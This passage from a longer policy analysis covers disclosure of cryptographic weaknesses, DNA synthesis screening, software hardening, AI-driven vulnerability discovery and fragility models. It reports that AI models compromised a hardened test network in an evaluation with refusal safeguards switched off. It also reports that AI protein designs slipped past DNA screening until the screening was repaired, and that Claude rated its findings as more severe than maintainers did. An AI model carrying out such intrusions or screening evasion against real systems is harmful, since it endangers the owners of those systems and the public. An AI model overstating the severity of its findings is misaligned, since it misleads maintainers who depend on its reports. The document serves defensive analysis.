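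These figures help explain why the government announced the problem without describing it. An announcement raises r, because rivals learn that there is something to find, but it also lowers T, because people hurry. As an invented example, suppose that under complete silence r is 0.5 and the migration takes four years, so rT is 2 and the chance of success is 14%. If a vague announcement doubles r to 1 but cuts the migration to one year, rT falls to 1 and the chance rises to 37%. Geo News reported that Google and Mozilla sped up their migrations after the announcement.

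The pause is harder to justify in this way. Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, separated caution in disclosing discoveries from slowing discovery itself. Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports the first and opposes the second. People trust an encryption method because experts have attacked it for decades and failed, so research into attacks is also how the defence improves. AI may even help to prove how much effort breaking a system must take. Goldwasser also doubts that mathematical discoveries can stay within one country or a handful of companies, in which case slowing legitimate research would not stop anyone else. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.)

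Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, sided with the government on who should decide. He called encryption a special case because the state's interest in it is so strong. According to Geo News, the NSA has since proposed going further, with security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at significant findings. It is unclear whether these would be legal requirements.

### Screening DNA orders

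Companies that make DNA to order receive a sequence from the customer and ship the physical molecule. Those that screen orders verify who the customer is and use software to compare the sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If the software flags an order, an expert examines the match and finds out whether the customer has a legitimate use for the sequence. Manufacturers of benchtop machines, which let a laboratory make its own DNA, can build similar checks into the device.

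DNA manufacturers began screening orders voluntarily in the early 2000s, and cost has been a problem ever since. DNA keeps getting cheaper, but the experts who review flagged orders don't, so their work takes up a growing share of the price. In 2009 two large manufacturers proposed a fully automatic check against a preset, regularly updated list of dangerous sequences, which would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough. Epstein and colleagues recount that the manufacturers withdrew the plan within months after criticism.

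The list of dangerous DNA sequences is hazardous knowledge too. SecureDNA, a free screening system that began at MIT in 2019, compares DNA orders with its database while both are encrypted, so customers can keep their designs confidential and nobody can use the database as a guide to what is dangerous.

Screening has performed poorly in at least one realistic test. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (2026) cites an exercise in which 36 of 38 providers filled orders they should have stopped, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the industry's screening consortium.

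A few unreliable providers can undo much of the benefit, because a malicious buyer needs only one. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want 90% of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030. A buyer who had to guess which providers were in the other 10% would face a nine in ten chance of detection on the first attempt, but a buyer who knew could go straight to one of them. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies that keep buyers from finding out which providers might let an order through. This is sensible, but it makes the protection depend on information that could leak.

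### The legal status of DNA screening

The US government first issued screening guidance in 2010 and kept it voluntary when revising it in 2023. A 2024 framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from providers that screen, starting in April 2025, but a new presidential order overrode it in mid-2025.

The government issued a replacement on 5 November 2026. Federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers, which must verify customers and screen orders. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, ending in October 2027 (Wang, 2026, *New US rules for regulating synthetic DNA*). Drew Endy of Stanford University said the move from voluntary to verified screening was real progress.

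The policy leaves out buyers without federal funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could cover them with existing legislative text. California has separate purchasing rules for its state universities. Wang also reports that the policy covers only newly made machines and that the agency responsible for much of the work has no assured funding for it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that people can modify pathogens without synthetic DNA and wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals.

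Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own screening rules. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to sell to American laboratories. This would increase the number of providers that screen, but it wouldn't give providers a reason to screen if they don't need American customers.

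### A gap in the software and its repair

In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI could weaken DNA screening. Most screening software looks for similarity to known dangerous sequences. AI design tools can propose a protein with an unfamiliar sequence but a predicted shape similar to that of a dangerous protein. In tests run only on computers, the software did not reliably detect such designs.

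The team treated the gap as a security flaw and worked with the makers of the screening software to repair it. The repaired tools detected about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Microsoft Research calls this a "cybersecurity-style response" and says the project also led to a modified form of peer review.

Readers of the article can learn that the problem existed and how well the repair worked, but not enough to repeat the attack. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an organisation in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and code. It sorts them into tiers by hazard, reviews each request for access and requires approved users to sign an agreement.

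Delay probably helped more here than it can for encryption. The design tools were freely available, so r may well have been high, but updating screening software takes far less time than replacing the world's encryption. If r were 2 and the fix took three months, the chance of finishing it in time would be 61%.

The repair has held up so far. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) gave four repaired tools a harder test. Two passed without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. Separate laboratory work with harmless proteins suggests that it is hard to use current design tools to make a protein that both works and escapes the repaired software. Wittmann and colleagues again left the data with IBBIS.

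They also expect this kind of software to become less effective as design tools improve. If a tool could design working proteins that resemble almost nothing known, a search for resemblance would fail. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) therefore proposes screening for what a sequence would do, starting with toxins because they are the easiest case. No such system was ready for routine use in mid-2026.

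### Secrecy, unequal access and slower defence

Critics object that secrecy leaves defenders guessing. After the 2 December announcement, outside experts tried to work out from the NSA's guidance which encryption methods were affected, and bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Nobody outside the NSA can tell whether it already knew of the weaknesses. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, wrote that the people who know the details are, as far as he understands, sworn to secrecy and would lose access to information if they spoke. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) fears a rushed migration, which costs more than a planned one and can take important systems down. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak, and he wants NIST, the civilian standards agency, to speak for the government instead of the NSA.

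Defenders can replace an encryption method without knowing its flaw, so keeping the mathematics secret hardly hinders them. Withholding the names of the affected methods is harder to justify, because an organisation with a thousand systems and money to replace a hundred this year needs to know where to start. Naming the methods would raise r somewhat, but experts were already guessing which they were, so the increase might be small compared with the time defenders would save.

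Staged access also favours those who are let in first. Large companies learned of the problem early, while a small firm that depends on the same encryption had to wait for the announcement. One of Reuters's sources said that under the NSA's proposed rules, some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. American AI companies employ many foreign experts and would have to get exemptions for them or restrict the research to American staff. Some inequality is unavoidable because keeping a secret means excluding people, but nationality is a crude test of who needs to know. IBBIS decides according to the applicant's purpose, which seems a better model for science. Monrad and colleagues similarly want DNA to remain cheap and easy to obtain for legitimate customers.

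Whether restrictions slow the defence more than the attack depends on how rivals would get the knowledge. They can discover it themselves or steal it, so r is the sum of the rates of discovery and theft. Pausing research at American companies leaves less to steal but does not slow independent discovery elsewhere. Restricting access to the results also makes theft harder, and it lets the defenders keep working. The pause is therefore justified only if theft is the main danger and the companies cannot prevent it by tighter security alone. Soghoian expects the policy to fail because foreign companies will do the same research, and told Reuters there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". By some estimates, Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones, and Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause.

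## Hardening critical software

Keeping a weakness secret, as AI companies did with their cryptographic findings, helps only if somebody repairs the affected software in the meantime. Software is unusually easy to repair because one update can fix millions of machines, but a flaw in their shared code can also put all of them at risk.

### One flaw in every copy

Take the earlier example of a flaw that costs $10,000 to find (s) and $1 to use against each computer (a), and suppose that each compromised computer costs its owner $1,000 (h). An attacker who uses it against N computers achieves an amplification of

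N × h / (s + N × a).

The attacker causes about 10 cents of damage per dollar spent when attacking one computer, and about $990 per dollar when attacking a million. If the attack is a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, the figure for a million computers rises to about $100,000 because the attacker pays the per-computer cost only once.

Defenders also benefit from scale, because a software maker has to write each fix only once. That benefit is limited because every owner has to install the fix, and attackers can look for owners who haven't.

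*Hardening* a system means changing it to make it harder to break into or misuse. Each method rules out some kinds of attack and depends on certain assumptions.

### Memory-safe languages

A program written in C or C++ can read or write outside the memory reserved for its data. If it reserves space for 32 characters and copies in 40, the extra eight overwrite whatever is stored next to that space. It can also keep using memory it has already released. Attackers can sometimes use these mistakes to take control of the program. *Memory-safe* languages such as Rust, Java and Python prevent them. Rust catches many before the program runs, and it stops a running program that tries to use a position outside a list.

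Microsoft and the developers of Google's Chrome browser have each attributed about 70% of their serious flaws to memory errors. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had published 95 CVE records, the standard public entries for security flaws, for problems its models had found in open-source software. It classed 65 of them as memory errors, a similar share. Most of the other 30 were mistakes that a memory-safe language would not prevent, such as accepting a forged certificate or letting someone skip the login.

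Attackers can succeed by exploiting the remaining third. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), criminals or spies had used only two of the flaws credited to Anthropic. Neither was a memory error. One let outsiders send commands to a website's database, and the other let them forge a login session.

The protection also has exceptions. Rust programmers can mark parts of a program as "unsafe", which permits operations the compiler cannot check, and many Rust programs use older libraries written in C. At least two of the 65 memory errors were in Rust code.

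Developers can make software safer without replacing all its old code at once. Google writes much of Android's new code in memory-safe languages and leaves most of the old code alone. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to under 20% in 2025, partly because old code has fewer flaws left after people have spent years finding and fixing them.

### Machine-checked proofs

Testing covers the inputs that somebody tries, while a proof can cover all of them. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls memory and decides what every other program may do. Gerwin Klein and colleagues published the proof in 2009. They wrote a specification of how the kernel should respond to every request, and proved that the C code never does anything else. If B stands for the set of possible behaviours, the theorem is

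B(code) ⊆ B(specification).

The specification contains no memory errors, crashes or endless loops, so the kernel's code has none either. A later proof showed that a program can change data only if it has permission. Another showed that a program cannot read other programs' secrets through the kernel, except what it can infer from timing. A small, separate program checked every step of the proof, so users don't have to trust the people who wrote it.

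The seL4 theorem assumes that the processor works as documented and that the start-up code and some hand-written low-level code are correct. The first version also assumed that the compiler was correct, but later work removed that assumption for some processors. The theorem applies only to particular versions of the kernel on particular processors, and it does not rule out flaws in programs that run on seL4. The specification can also be wrong, in which case code that matches it will be wrong too.

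The main obstacle to formal verification has been the labor it takes. The seL4 kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and its proof took about 20 person-years, including the development of tools. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines. AI has probably made the 20-person-year figure out of date, because it is well suited to writing proofs, where a checker rejects every mistake. People still have to decide what the specification should require.

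### Isolation with minimal permissions

A program that converts images doesn't need to read passwords or open network connections. If the operating system blocks both, an attacker who takes over the program can't do either. This compartmentalization limits the damage to what the program was allowed to access.

In a test for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, engineers installed seL4 on an unmanned helicopter and gave professional hackers full control of the compartment that ran the camera. The hackers could not break out of it or disrupt the flight.

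This method depends on programs being unable to escape their compartments. In October 2026 the makers of Wasmtime, which runs untrusted programs in isolation, fixed two critical flaws that could have let those programs escape (The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026)). Anthropic's list includes a flaw in Firecracker, which Amazon uses to keep its cloud customers' programs apart. A proof like seL4's is most valuable for the code that enforces this separation, because that code is small and everything else depends on it. Permissions also have to be narrow, because an accounting program that is allowed to make payments can make fraudulent ones without leaving its compartment.

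In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann trace most of the techniques needed for secure software to the 1960s and 1970s, including systems in which a program needs an explicit token for each resource it uses. They see adoption as the obstacle, because a computer industry worth trillions of dollars is built on other designs. They propose gradually building secure systems inside existing ones until the old parts become unnecessary. The approach is modeled on building codes that require earthquake reinforcement only when an owner renovates.

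### Faster patching

If the repair works, a patch removes one known flaw from every machine that installs it, but it does nothing about unknown flaws. It also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw with almost no effort, then attack machines that still run the old version.

Software companies have long managed this risk with fixed delays. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the usual convention, in which researchers publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available if that comes first. Those 45 days give users time to update, but an attacker with a capable AI model can use them to study the patch. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, now wants patches installed within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

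Faster patching also leads to mistakes. The Hacker News cites work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode showing that patches written by AI can introduce new weaknesses.

### Gradual rollout of updates

An update can itself cause damage, because it reaches every copy of the software, just as a flaw does. Three failures at two companies had much in common.

| | CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 |
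|---|---|---|---|
| What the company sent out | A data file for its security software on Windows | A data file for recognising automated visitors | A setting that switched off an internal testing tool |
| What went wrong | The program looked for a 21st value when there were only 20 | The file exceeded a limit of 200 entries | Old code tried to use something that was missing |
| Extent | About 8.5 million computers | Much of the company's global network | About 28% of its web traffic |
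| Duration | 78 minutes until withdrawal, then days of repairs | About three hours, with full recovery after nearly six | 25 minutes |

CrowdStrike let customers stay a version or two behind on its software, and Cloudflare released new software in stages. But both companies treated data files and settings as harmless and sent them everywhere at once.

CrowdStrike's software runs inside the Windows kernel, so its error crashed the whole computer. Many machines crashed again at every restart, before they could download the corrected file, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Cloudflare recovered faster because it controls its own servers.

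The two Cloudflare outages also show the limits of memory-safe languages. The program that failed in November was written in Rust. It detected that a file was too long and stopped, as it was programmed to do, and websites that depended on it became unreachable. In December the fault was in older code written in Lua, while a newer Rust version of the same system kept working because Rust's stricter rules had prevented that particular mistake.

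After the second outage, Cloudflare started a programme called *Code Orange: Fail Small*. The company planned to release settings and data files in the same stages as software, and to reverse changes automatically if errors increased. Programs that received a damaged file would keep using the last good one. CrowdStrike also introduced staged releases for its data files and gave customers more control over when they received them.

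If the first stage of an update covers a share f of N machines and somebody stops the update before the second stage, at most f × N machines fail. With a first stage of 1%, CrowdStrike's file would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. This assumes that the fault becomes visible during the first stage. In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds. The code could lie dormant for up to two weeks, and about 18,000 customers installed the update.

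Gradual rollout also conflicts with fast patching. Cloudflare's December outage happened while the company was hurrying to protect customers from a newly announced flaw in other companies' software. Suppose one update in a thousand disables every machine that receives it, and attackers compromise 0.1% of unpatched machines a day. Sending a patch to every machine at once disables 0.1% of them on average. Testing it on 1% of machines for a day leads to about the same average losses, because the other 99% stay exposed for that day, but the worst faulty update then disables 1% of machines instead of all of them. If attackers compromise 1% of unpatched machines a day, losses from waiting a day are ten times as high, and the first stage should last an hour or two.

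### Cheaper repairs and rewrites

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025, measured how well AI could find and repair flaws without human help. Seven teams entered automatic systems in the final. The systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used programs, more than three quarters of the total, and repaired 43. In the semi-final a year earlier, they had found 37%. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11. On average, each task cost about $152 and submitting a patch took 45 minutes.

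Rewriting old programs has also become much cheaper. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude moved its roughly 535,000 lines in 11 days. According to Engineer's Codex in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026), GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer, who did most of it with a team's support, put the AI bill at about $120,000 (about 15 cents a line, not counting salaries) and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

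Moving from Zig to Rust can remove memory errors, but a faithful translation keeps every mistake in the program's logic. Both projects had paid engineers who knew the program and could tell whether the new version behaved correctly, but many of the old systems that most need rewriting have no such engineers.

### What Glasswing found and what got fixed

*Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic began the project in April 2026 with about 50 partners and added about 150 in June. The partners use Claude models to search their own software for flaws. They had verified at least 129,000 by July, according to The Hacker News. More than 33,000 of the flaws found by the partners and Anthropic were rated high or critical in severity. The partners' total comes from a survey of some of them and doesn't show how many flaws were repaired.

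Anthropic searches open-source software for vulnerabilities and publishes the status of each finding. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the May figures for reports and patches in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Average increase per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
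| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 | 3 |

At three patches a day, the maintainers would need almost four years to deal with the existing reports, even if no new ones arrived, though some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it. Outside companies had confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, so most of the remaining reports are probably valid. But Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without such a review.

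Anthropic attributes the delay to a shortage of people to check reports and to write and distribute fixes. In May, serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers, often volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies repairing their own code did better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, and customers of Anthropic's security tool fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic has since offered $35 million in credits to help secure open-source software, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

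Critics doubt Anthropic's figures and the importance of its findings. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release. The security company VulnCheck, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts only 217 repairs in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with 629 on Anthropic's dashboard. But VulnCheck has also found 442 CVE records that credit Anthropic, which suggests that 217 is too low. VulnCheck's criticism of the findings' quality is stronger. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities and rated six as minor, with nine still to assess. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to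 Trickle In*, found that among findings assessed by both Claude and software maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%.

A count of repairs also doesn't tell a defender how many flaws are left. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Similarly, if two independent searches find n₁ and n₂ flaws, with m in common, the program has roughly

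n₁ × n₂ / m

flaws in total. Searches that find 100 and 80 flaws with 20 in common suggest about 400, of which 240 are still unknown. AI models probably tend to find the same flaws, which raises m and makes the estimate too low.

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them high-severity. Shortly afterwards, a stronger model led Mozilla to 271 flaws. Fixing everything one model can find therefore gives little protection against the next model, unless the repair removes a whole class of flaws.

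### The Zero Energy test

The best evidence against relying on ordinary hardening comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that follows many of the recommended defensive practices. A security firm helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate way in (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

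*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised the target in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. No model had completed AISI's earlier, easier network until April, when one succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

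The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. A real company's security team would have had a median of 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra, though it would have to keep watch at night and at weekends.

Even so, good practice did not keep these models out. If a $168 break-in costs a company $5 million, the amplification is about 30,000. The cost of searching had been the main protection for many networks, and no useful consumption cap is low enough to restore that protection. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. OpenAI reserves that rating for models that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems,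 or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets.

The test doesn't show how the same models would fare against formally verified software, because Zero Energy represented a well-run company, not a system with proofs. A correct proof rules out certain attacks, however capable the attacker, as long as its assumptions hold. But verifying the kernel on every computer would not by itself secure a company network. A verified system will still admit an intruder who has a valid password, for example, because its specification requires it to. The designers would also have to prove limits on who can reach what across the whole network, which would take a much larger specification than seL4's.

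Some real products still resist AI attacks. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular tested the model on actual software and hardware. It solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category, "Elite". The assessment did not cover the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Old equipment and slow patching

Most attacks don't need an undiscovered flaw. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but none of the weaknesses they exploited were new (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). In many of these cases, a fix or a safer configuration already exists but has not been applied.

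WannaCry, a worm that spread to about 150 countries in May 2017, exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched 59 days earlier. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 health service trusts in England. Britain's National Audit Office found that all the infected health organisations were using unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows.

Suppose a share u of machines can never be updated, and the owners of the rest install a patch after an average of τ days, at random. The share still exposed after t days is

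u + (1 − u) × e^(−t/τ).

If u is 5% and τ is 30 days, 9.7% of machines are still exposed after three months. Halving τ lowers that to 5.2%, but reducing τ further cannot bring it below 5%. Among a million machines, that 5% is 50,000 that a worm could still infect.

AI mostly speeds up the work that comes before a patch is installed. If finding and repairing a flaw takes 24 days and installing the patch everywhere takes another 76, making the first part ten times faster shortens the total from 100 days to about 78. Hospitals and factories have good reason to install patches slowly, because a failed update can stop a scanner or a production line. Some equipment stays in use for decades, even after its maker has stopped supporting it or gone out of business.

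The number of patches to install is also rising. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers, so attacks are likely to grow while automated defences lag behind (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes somebody else's server, whereas a defender's agent that crashes a server causes the outage it was supposed to prevent.

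If equipment cannot be repaired, its owner can isolate it. A hospital can put an old scanner on a separate network that accepts connections from only one computer, which makes the scanner's security flaw harder to reach but does not remove it. The NCSC's advice to expose less to the internet works the same way. Replacing the equipment is a more lasting solution, but many organisations have avoided spending the money. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment.

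Peterson and colleagues' most urgent recommendation was to upgrade the software of the American power grid so that each program needs an explicit token for every resource it uses. They did not expect a disaster to speed up this kind of change. They thought that after a major breach, organisations would probably put even more effort into familiar methods that had already failed, because managers are least willing to try unfamiliar ones during an emergency.

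## How protected systems become fragile again

A protective measure that works well in its first year can work much less well in its twentieth, even if nobody has weakened it. A power grid with spare capacity attracts more demand, and a forest without fires accumulates fuel. In both cases, growth uses up the safety margin that the measure created.

### The forest-fire model

The simplest version of the argument is a model of a forest on a large grid. Trees sprout slowly at random on empty cells. Occasionally lightning strikes a random cell, and if it holds a tree, that tree burns along with every tree connected to it through neighbouring cells. A sparse forest has only small clusters of trees, so fires stay small and the forest gets denser. Once clusters stretch across much of the grid, a single strike can burn a large part of the forest and thin it out again.

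Tree growth raises the forest's density and fires lower it, so the forest stays close to the critical density at which fires start to spread almost without limit. Physicists call this *self-organised criticality*, the tendency of certain large systems to reach a critical state from any starting point without anybody tuning them (Clar, Drossel and Schwabl, 1996, *Forest fires and other examples of self-organized criticality*).

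In this model, trees disappear only by burning. Suppose 100 hectares of forest grow each year, and that small fires burn 60 of them and large fires 40. If crews put out every small fire, the forest gets denser until large fires burn about 100 hectares a year. (The true figure would be somewhat lower, because a denser forest has less room for new trees.)

Real forests are much more complicated than this model, and according to the review *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, nobody seriously proposes it as an accurate picture of them. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) used a more realistic simulation in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*. They simulated thousands of fires under identical conditions, changing only how hard crews fought them. With maximum firefighting, the largest 1% of fires made up 91% of the burned area,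 compared with 4% when nobody fought the fires.

The large fires' share rose mainly because crews had put out the small ones, and the total burned area was still lower than without firefighting. The trend is more worrying. As fuel accumulated, the burned area grew by 3.7% a year under maximum firefighting, which doubled it in 19 years. Without firefighting, it grew by 0.7% a year and took 94 years to double.

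### Blackouts in a growing grid

Dobson and colleagues argue that power grids behave in a similar way. Demand has historically grown by about 2% a year, which uses up spare capacity. Blackouts lead engineers to strengthen the lines that failed, which adds capacity. A strong grid has few blackouts, so it gets few upgrades and demand catches up. In the earlier example of a thousand identical components, cascades stayed small at an average load of 60% of the breaking point, but λ reached 1 at 80%. At 2% growth a year, the load rises from 60% to 80% in about 14.5 years.

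*Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation* (Newman, Carreras and colleagues, 2011) tested what happens to protective measures on a simulated power grid. Demand on the grid rises slowly and varies at random from day to day. Some lines fail by chance, and the program recalculates the flows and cuts off customers if necessary. Each overloaded line may then fail too, which can overload others. After a blackout, the program slightly raises the load limits of the lines that failed.

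Dobson and colleagues describe one such measure, which represents operators who are very good at handling small emergencies. Under this measure, overloaded lines did not fail as long as there were fewer than 10 of them. On a network of 118 nodes, small outages became rarer, as intended, but large blackouts became more common once the grid had adjusted to the measure.

Invented figures can illustrate the effect. Suppose a grid would have 500 small blackouts, with 1 to 10 line outages each, and 100 larger ones. If the measure cuts the small ones by 40% but the larger ones rise by 110%, the numbers are:

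| Line outages in the blackout | Without the measure | With the measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 500 | 300 |
| More than 10 | 100 | 210 |
| All blackouts | 600 | 510 |

The measure prevents 200 small blackouts but adds 110 larger ones, so the total number of blackouts falls by 15%. If the average larger blackout does more than about 1.8 times as much damage as the average small one, the measure increases the total damage.

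In the simulation, the increase in large blackouts appears only in the long term, after demand has used up the margin. A regulator who reviewed such a measure too early might therefore see only its benefits.

The simulation uses the simplified DC model of power flow, so it leaves out voltage problems like those that blacked out Spain and Portugal. It also ignores the timing of events, faulty protection equipment and human error. Engineers in the model can strengthen existing lines but cannot build new ones. Demand keeps growing at the same rate whatever happens, but in places where demand is flat, nothing uses up the margin.

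Researchers also disagree about whether real grids work like this. Dobson and colleagues say that how close grids are to their model's equilibrium is an open question. Weron and Simonsen, in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, analysed a record of North American blackouts and concluded that their findings cast doubt on self-organised criticality as an explanation. The simulation is good evidence that a sensible measure can backfire, but not that most do. Newman, Carreras and colleagues found that large blackouts increased only in some cases. A measure can also make blackouts of all sizes rarer while leaving the ratio of large to small ones unchanged.

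### The levee effect

People may also take more risk because they feel protected. In the 1940s the geographer Gilbert White described how levees along American rivers encouraged people to build on the land behind them. The levees stopped ordinary floods, but an extreme flood then destroyed far more than it would have before. This is now called the *levee effect*.

Suppose floods destroy $100 million of property once every 20 years on average, which costs $5 million a year. A levee reduces the frequency to once every 200 years, and the yearly cost falls to $500,000. If people then build until the property at risk is worth $2 billion, the yearly cost rises to $10 million, twice what it was without the levee. The average loss exceeds its original level only if the property grows more than tenfold in value, but any new building increases the damage from a flood that gets past the levee.

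Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* cites a 1998 report that attributed rising losses from natural disasters to the concentration of people and buildings in dangerous places. That fits the levee effect, although people also move to coasts and rivers for reasons unrelated to levees.

*Long-Term Effect of the n-1 Criterion on Cascading Line Outages* (Ren, Dobson and Carreras, 2008) describes a similar problem on power grids. A stronger line makes the grid safer until people use it to send more power, much as a wider road relieves congestion until more people drive on it.

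In the earlier amplification formula, M/d, growing demand reduces the distance d to the threshold, and building behind a levee increases the possible loss M. If both happen at once, the effects multiply.

### Designs tuned to expected shocks

Carlson and Doyle showed that good design can also make a system fragile. In their version of the forest, a forester knows where lightning usually strikes and arranges the trees and firebreaks to save as many trees as possible on average. The best design has many small patches where lightning is common and a few large ones where it is rare. On a 32-by-32 grid, trees still covered more than 90% of the forest after an average fire.

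Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved a continuous version of the model exactly. (This is Mark Newman, not the David Newman of the blackout study.) If p is the chance of a spark per hectare, the best patch size is proportional to

p^(−2/3).

A forester who divides a forest into patches with firebreaks should make the patches a hundred times larger where sparks are a thousand times rarer. This is sensible as long as the forester is right about where lightning tends to strike. If lightning starts to strike everywhere equally, large fires can become more common than small ones. A single gap in a firebreak also joins two patches into one.

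Carlson and Doyle call this *highly optimized tolerance*, and other researchers call such systems "robust yet fragile". Carlson and Doyle stress that their forest is not a realistic model of anything in particular, but they see the same pattern in computer networks, which easily cope with the loss of a router but are extremely sensitive to bugs in the network software. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) gives the example of an organism that can withstand large changes in its environment but dies when a microbe damages the mechanism that lets it do so. Spain's 2025 blackout is another example, because the grid's defence plans could handle a shortage of generation but not excessive voltage.

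Records of real wildfires fit this tuned model better than the self-organised one. Moritz, Morais and colleagues (2005), in *Wildfires, complexity, and highly optimized tolerance*, compared both models with several sets of American and Australian records. Fires above a given size are only about 1.4 times as common as fires above ten times that size in the self-organised model, and about 3.2 times as common in the tuned model. The tuned model's ratio is close to the records over much of their range. It is unclear why a wild forest would look optimised, since Moritz and colleagues know of no process that selects whole ecosystems for this.

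The difference matters for policy because a better design can only delay large failures if growth always drives a system back to its critical point. If these failures instead happen where the designer provided less protection, a different design can prevent them.

### Bode's sensitivity integral

Control engineers have an exact result about this kind of trade-off. A feedback system, such as an autopilot, measures an error and acts to reduce it. Let L(s) describe how strongly the whole loop responds, and let

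S = 1/(1 + L).

Feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance at frequency ω by |S(jω)|, where j is the square root of −1. A value of 0.5 means that feedback halves the effect, and a value of 2 means that it doubles it. The American engineer Hendrik Bode proved that, under certain conditions,

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = 0.

The logarithm is negative where feedback damps disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the two areas must cancel. If an autopilot halves disturbances over a band of frequencies, it must double them over another band of the same width, or amplify them by about 7% over a band ten times as wide. Engineers call this the *waterbed effect*, because pushing down on a waterbed in one place raises it somewhere else.

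Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, give the conditions:

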